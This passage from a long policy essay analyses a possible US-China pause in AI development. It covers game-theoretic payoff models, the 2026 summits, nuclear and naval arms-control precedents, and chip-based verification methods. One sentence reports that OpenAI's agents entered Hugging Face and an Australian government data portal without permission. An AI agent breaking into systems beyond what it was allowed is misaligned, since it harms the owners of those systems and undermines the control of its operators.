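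A common ceiling would change this. The paper doesn't model one, but we can calculate that each state would get a payoff of 0.50 if both paused and the follower drew level. That is much more than the follower gets by racing, and almost exactly what the leader would get by pausing alone. With no lead and C at 2, the two states are also in the Trust range, so neither wants to race if it trusts the other. In this example, the leader loses almost nothing by giving up its lead, because it was going to hold back anyway.

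The formulas also imply that both states always do better if both pause than if both race, because racing leaves their chances of winning unchanged and adds the risk of catastrophe. The leader gains more from a joint pause than the follower because it has the better chance of winning the prize that a catastrophe would destroy. That result depends on the assumption that a joint pause preserves each side's chances of winning.

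Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. The states choose only once, so neither can respond to what the other does. The follower learns nothing from the leader, although borrowing could account for much of China's progress. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If the figure were 5 per cent, a joint pause between equal rivals would need a C of about 2.9 to be stable, compared with 1.6 at 15 per cent. Greater uncertainty makes a pause easier to reach. If σ doubles, equal rivals pause without needing trust at a C of 2.2 instead of 8.9. Nobody can convert a seven-month lead into a value of Δ, so the model can't be used to tell which outcome applies to the United States and China.

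The paper, which had not been peer reviewed, argues that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. The paper's evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the government safety institutes founded since 2023, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Public concern has clearly grown, but a government may still think that losing the race is worse than the risk of losing control of AI.

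### What the American side wants

Trump rejected a slowdown after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He estimated the US lead at a year to a year and a half, and said China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. A leader that expected to stay ahead would reason this way. His estimate is about double the measured lag, which would lead him to overestimate how much the US would give up under a common ceiling.

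By November Trump's tone had changed. On the 20th he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because AI might be too powerful. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would cover or when negotiations would begin. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred name for AI, "super intelligence" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). In Roussel's model, this belief corresponds to a W close to 1, which makes a pause harder to justify.

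Other American officials have also separated safety talks from limits on development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks, told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but won't let it "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An incident channel fits these views because it does not reduce the American lead.

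Talks may also help the leader learn about its rival, a benefit the speed table doesn't include. Former US officials think talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. China would presumably learn about American weaknesses too, and the US, as the leader, has more to reveal.

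Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the leading laboratories to go further. His September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that AI is starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposes putting independent evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

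Evaluators needn't reduce the United States' lead much, but a slowdown among American companies would, unless Chinese companies slowed down too. Amodei has long supported chip controls, and in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek he argued that they could keep the United States and its allies ahead. Chip controls are compatible with a slowdown, since a larger lead gives a country more time to be careful, as in Armstrong's model. The two policies could still conflict in negotiations, because China is unlikely to welcome a slowdown while the United States is trying to hold it back. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that bind its competitors.

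### What China wants

China officially favours cooperation on AI safety but rejects limits that would keep it behind. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 19 November Xi told Trump the two countries should coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new American chip rule the same week. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. A common ceiling would fit that principle well, but a freeze at each country's current level would be hard to reconcile with it.

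Chinese negotiators seem to want more specific rules on incidents than the Americans have announced. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on people involved in the talks. It suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. It also proposes giving more countries a say, which could weaken American influence over the rules.

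The American lead is small enough to give China a reason to refuse a freeze. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He was discussing the talks in general, but his point also applies to a freeze, which would require China to give up gains it expects to make.

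Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). These judgements can both be right, because a confident leader sees little danger in talking but also little benefit in a binding limit. Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

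### What the talks have produced

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the two leaders did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

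Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for informing each other, and probably employ technical staff to do it. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gets into websites or other systems without permission. OpenAI's agents did this in 2026, when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal. If such an agent entered Chinese infrastructure, a quick explanation could stop China from mistaking an accident for an attack.

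Before the Shenzhen summit on 18 and 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But the main result he announced afterwards was that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

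The new military understanding is weak in its present form. It does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. It also does not reduce the leading country's advantage, since a country can keep a human in charge of its weapons and still train the strongest model it can.

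Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two governments had scheduled their formal AI dialogue separately from the summit, for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The agreements announced by 21 November consisted of a continuing dialogue, an incident channel without published rules, an unwritten military understanding and a promise of guardrails. None of them limits how capable a model either country may build.

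Some analysts think that even these talks favour the follower. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, argues that Xi wants to prolong them, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Delay would help China if it used the time to close the gap, but so far the talks have not stopped the United States from trying to increase its lead. It tightened its chip controls in the week of the summit.

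### A freeze the follower refused

The United States offered to put atomic energy under international control in June 1946, when no other country had the bomb. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, proposed an authority that would own or manage uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants and send inspectors into every country. Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system was working.

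The American plan's final aim was a common ceiling of zero bombs, but its early stages would have worked much like a freeze. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its own project and admit inspectors while the United States still had its weapons. Even after the United States destroyed them, its scientists would have known how to build more. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban and destroy all atomic bombs before setting up the controls. A UN commission approved the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it then failed in the Security Council.

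The Soviet refusal fits the speed table. Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb and tested one in 1949, so a freeze would have denied him a capability he was about to get. But Stalin also had reasons unrelated to speed, above all his dislike of foreign inspectors, and might have refused any plan that let them in.

The United States probably overestimated how long its nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. A leader that expects such a long monopoly has little reason to offer the follower better terms. Better terms might not have succeeded, but the United States would have given up less by offering them than Groves believed.

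A follower will sometimes accept an inferior position. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to keep three tonnes of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each had. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought Japan couldn't afford a building race against the much richer United States and would fall further behind without the treaty. The United States could have outbuilt Japan but signed anyway, partly because Congress didn't want to pay for the ships. In 1934, after its navy had turned against the limits, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

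Chinese laboratories share some of Japan's problems, since they have far less money and fewer chips than their American rivals. If the chip rule left them a year or more behind and falling further back, the Chinese government might start to want a freeze. By then a freeze would appeal less to the American government, which would agree only if it valued safety or lower costs more than the extra lead, as Congress did with the ships.

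### A lead the leader kept

In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets. That spring, each superpower proposed a ban. The United States, which had been testing these missiles since 1968, offered to ban further tests and deployment, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union, which hadn't yet tested one, offered to ban production and deployment but allow tests. The American proposal would have preserved the US lead in tested technology, while the Soviet proposal would have let the Soviet Union catch up. Neither side accepted the other's terms.

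The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, which American negotiators could accept partly because their own missiles would carry more warheads. The Soviet Union first tested multiple-warhead missiles in 1973 and began to deploy them around 1975. Its missiles were also larger, and the SS-18 could carry up to ten warheads, compared with three on the American Minuteman III.

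By the late 1970s, American planners feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side of the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about a world in which both countries had such weapons. In terms of the speed table, the United States had acted as if it would keep its lead, but the follower then narrowed it.

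A ban on multiple-warhead missiles might have failed anyway, because satellites could count launchers but not the warheads inside each missile, and the Soviet Union refused the inspections that the United States wanted. The lead also gave the United States more warheads for several years and helped it accept the limits on launchers. But if an AI agreement left out the capability in which the United States led by seven months, China might match it before the two governments had finished negotiating the next agreement.

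## Whether an agreement would hold between private and state-directed systems

An agreement to pause AI development would hold only if each country could discover a secret advance by the other and respond within months. Private ownership makes it harder for the American government to make its laboratories comply, while the Chinese government could stop its laboratories faster. The Chinese government could also hide a secret programme better, and outsiders would probably hear about an American one sooner. Inspections could partly make up for this difference, though both governments have reasons to fear inspectors.

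### The temptation to break out

Gan models a pause as a game between two governments. Each can keep to the pause or attempt a breakout, a secret advance while the agreement is in force. The table gives one government's payoff in each case.

| What happens | Payoff | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond | 3.2 | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 |
| Both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 |
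| Both race | 1.0 | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

Surviving is worth 1, and full strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries share that 4 equally unless one gets ahead. The first number in each calculation is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which is 90 per cent if neither country advances, 80 per cent if one does and 60 per cent if both do. The last number is what a country loses by developing AI (0.8) or pausing (0.2).

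Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses or advances. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

### What monitoring has to achieve

A country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme, which turns the breakout into an ordinary race. The time it has to do this is the response window, w. If monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m discoveries a month, the chance of catching it within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). A government will keep to the pause if the gamble of cheating is worth no more than complying:

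3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, so w is 12 and m must be at least 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. At that rate, the chance of discovering a breakout in time is 32 per cent, which is enough to deter one because a successful breakout gains 0.7 compared with complying, while a failed one loses 1.5.

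Monitoring also has to be affordable. In the example, monitoring at a rate of m discoveries a month costs each country 27m, and a joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, discoveries a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical response window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than either country gains from cooperating.

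Deterring a breakout is much easier than ensuring that it would fail. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, they would catch a breakout at the start of the pause only about half the time. A cautious government might therefore refuse an agreement that counts as workable in the game.

The threat to restart must also be believable, as it is in the example, where a government gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. NIPP (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles partly supports this view. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it, but it did not withdraw until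 2019. A response that took five years would come too late if the window were seven months.

### Why time works against a pause

Companies can keep installing more chips during a pause in capability research. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and takes less time to catch up, even though the capability gap hasn't changed.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
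|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on cooperation is no longer worthwhile. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would prevent the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart when it responds, the limit moves up to month 10.9.

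The countries could also make cooperation more valuable. If the follower agreed to do as much safety research as the leader and inspectors could confirm it, the limit would move to month 25.5. Another option, which Gan doesn't calculate, is for both countries to stop adding chips. The catch-up time in the equations would then stay constant, but Chinese companies would have to accept their chip shortage for as long as the agreement lasted.

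An agreement between more equal rivals is harder to keep. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from breaking the agreement would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the example's prices, but both would if it cost half as much.

This affects China even if it never gets that much compute. Under Gan's assumptions, the limit for a follower with a tenth of the leader's research compute falls between months 2.5 and 8.0, so a planned three-year pause might stop being worthwhile within its first year. Export controls lengthen the window by slowing Chinese research, which makes an agreement easier for the United States to police but less attractive to China.

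### How far to trust the dates

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint, and its dates depend on inputs Gan chose. No evidence supports the values of 1 and 4 for survival and control, and nobody has measured what monitoring would cost. The game also assumes that every discovery is true and public, whereas real intelligence is often ambiguous. Even with enough monitoring, both sides could still race if each expects the other to cheat.

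The results depend on how dangerous a race is. The payoffs above assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the chance is 80 per cent in the scenario that the catch-up times come from. At 80 per cent, the leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable until safety research has made a race less deadly. Cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the countries gain so little from a pause that the agreement fails almost at once.

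The game also treats the moment the follower passes the frozen frontier as decisive. But in the same scenario, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout would therefore be more tempting if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example in a cyber attack, than if only the final result mattered.

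If compute keeps growing and the follower can use it effectively for research, a secret programme will need less time later in a pause than it would earlier. The direction of this effect is more reliable than the dates.

### Binding private laboratories

An agreement with China wouldn't by itself make American AI companies pause. The US government would also need a law or contract that bound them.

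Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. They also promised an internal team to test those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing.

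The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments would stop a company from training a stronger model. Auditors who already knew the laboratories could help check a later pause, but Microsoft and Amazon, which own some of the largest data centres, did not sign.

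The administration has shown little interest in going further. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In a June executive order, the administration asked for access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

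Existing statutes don't fill the gap. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. New York has passed a similar law. Neither law limits how capable a model may be. The federal government has stronger powers over exports, which it used in June to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models. But restricting who may use a model doesn't stop its developer from training the next one.

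Congress could change this, as it did for chemical weapons. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and a law passed the next year required private chemical companies to declare their activities and admit international inspectors. Inspectors first visited commercial plants in 2000. Private ownership did not permanently prevent inspections, but a three-year delay would be too long for an AI pause. Cooperation in Gan's main example stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, so Congress would have to pass the law before the pause began.

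A law would also reassure China more than a president's promise. In 2018 President Trump left the nuclear agreement that President Obama had made with Iran, which was never ratified as a treaty. If China halted its laboratories, it would have to consider what the next American president might do.

### What a party-state can order

The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles than the US government. Its orders to Ant Group and Meta took effect without a court challenge, and a Chinese laboratory that received an order to stop training would probably obey.

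Obedience would be less certain if hundreds of companies and local governments could profit from ignoring the order. In 2021 China banned cryptocurrency mining, which, like AI, uses buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that China's reported share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero that July and was back above 20 per cent by September. The estimate relies on network addresses, which miners can disguise, but it suggests that many miners had kept operating in secret instead of closing. Frontier laboratories are fewer than miners and easier to watch, but China's many smaller developers would be a problem if training a dangerous model became cheap.

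A government that can order a company to stop can also order it to continue in secret. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep it secret. A private owner's statement that its laboratory had stopped would therefore give the United States little assurance if the Chinese government wanted the work to continue.

Restarting could be easier than stopping in the American system. Companies with idle chips and impatient shareholders would want to resume as soon as the government let them, so most of the delay would come from officials deciding whether the evidence of cheating was good enough.

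### Leaks and published models

Leaks are a form of monitoring that neither government has to pay for. At the start of a pause, leaks alone would provide the discoveries that Gan's game requires if employees exposed a secret programme within 31 months on average. By month 18, they would have to expose one within about 19 months on average. American employees can speak to reporters, members of Congress and the courts, and they often move to competing companies. A secret American programme therefore seems more likely to leak than a Chinese one.

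The difference in openness is one of degree. Unnamed insiders told reporters about DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei chips and the delays at Z.ai. American companies can also keep secrets when they work for the military. Lockheed's F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, and the government didn't acknowledge it until 1988. If the American government wanted to cheat, it could give a laboratory a classified contract and remove much of the openness that private ownership normally brings.

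Open-weight releases help outsiders follow Chinese progress, but during a pause the laboratories would have nothing new to publish. A laboratory that secretly trained a model would not publish its benchmark scores, so outsiders could not tell from the lack of releases whether it was complying or cheating.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union shows how long a state can hide a large programme from a treaty partner. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and the ban came into force in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The convention did not provide for inspections. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* reports that Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme since the convention began.

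Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian biotechnology and drug enterprises. Christopher Davis, a former British intelligence analyst, estimates in *Nuclear blindness* that it cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years. Separate defence ministry sites probably employed 15,000 people. The Soviet Union also had a programme called FERMENT, which applied the new technique of recombinant DNA to weapons. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, it began before the convention came into force.

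Other countries had suspicions. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. Britain got detailed evidence only in 1989, 14 years after the ban began, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, chose to defect.

The case warns that a legitimate business can provide cover for banned AI work. A data centre that serves customers can also train a banned model, just as a vaccine factory can also grow anthrax. The case also shows that civilian ownership proves very little in a state that controls its companies. But it is weaker evidence against agreements with inspections, since the convention had none. A biological weapons plant is also easier to hide than a large AI data centre because it needs much less electricity and equipment.

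### Counting chips and finding data centres

Inspectors could begin with methods that already exist. The simplest approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is to visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stay there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, but says they need many people and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspections are also intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists less invasive options, such as video inspections, and a newer idea of asking an owner at short notice to send back particular chips.

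Finding undeclared sites is harder. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips would be the first part to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrank. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller ones look too much like ordinary buildings.

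A secret programme might fit below that limit. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research needs only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. If the leader used a million H100s for research, the follower would need 17,000, which it could divide between two sites that satellites might miss. Training across separate sites is slower and harder, but becoming more practical.

Inspectors would also start with incomplete records. Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to named companies and attributed 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

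Tracking new chips from the factory would be more reliable because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and that three companies make the fast memory they need. To track Chinese chips, inspectors would also need access to SMIC's factories, which the Chinese government may regard as military secrets.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
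|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are at a declared site | Usable now | Intrusive and needs many inspectors |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now above about 10 megawatts | Small sites |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Feasible with the chipmakers' cooperation | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where a chip is | Needs better chip security | An owner could extract the secret key and fake the location |
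| Repeating part of a declared computation | Whether a data centre did the work it reported | Needs more research | Needs a data centre that both countries trust |
| Tamper-proof processor added to each chip | Whether a chip is doing its declared task | One version could be ready in under two years | Nobody has yet shown that it can resist a state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any size | Usable now | Frightened or loyal employees |

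Scher and Thiergart made the readiness estimates for the built-in checks, repeated computations and added processors. They think that verification is feasible even if governments need it soon, but that most methods require years of research first. They assume strong political support for an agreement, which neither government has shown.

Counting chips doesn't establish what a model can do. Nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable way to detect a harmful AI system in advance. An agreement that limited research would be even harder to check, because a new training method can begin as a few pages of notes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking such limits, some meant to find covert projects.

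### When inspection is itself a danger

Inspectors may learn things that have nothing to do with compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason rivals so seldom limit their weapons. An agreement must reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that its rival would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

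Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use what inspectors learnt to overthrow him. Without those inspections, the United States couldn't be sure that the programmes had ended, and it invaded in 2003.

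Admitting inspectors is less dangerous for a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites than for a closed country whose military runs the sites. In the open country, much of the information is already public and the sites contain few military secrets. By this reasoning, the United States could admit inspectors more safely than China could. China could still do so more safely than a state with only military laboratories, because Alibaba and Tencent own commercial data centres that inspectors could visit without entering a base. But visits to commercial sites alone would not reassure the United States about secret ones.

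AI adds a risk for the leader, because an inspector who examined an American laboratory's code or training records could take its methods home and help the follower catch up faster. Inspection would then shorten the response window it was supposed to protect. Gan's game leaves out this risk because it includes only the money and staff that monitoring requires. China would worry instead that an exact count of its chips would show the US government where export controls hurt most.

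*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that arms control is especially difficult when inspectors can't easily distinguish military from civilian uses and the technology has spread widely through the economy. AI has both problems. The same chip can be used to answer customers' questions and to help train a weapon system.

Past rivals often dealt with the danger by limiting only what they could watch from outside. Coe and Vaynman argue that naval limits between the world wars succeeded because spies could count large warships without inspections. Large data centres are the nearest equivalent in AI, so a limit on their number and size would be easier to accept than access to laboratories. The limit would need regular tightening, however. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a country could reach the same level after two years with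 an eighth of the chips.
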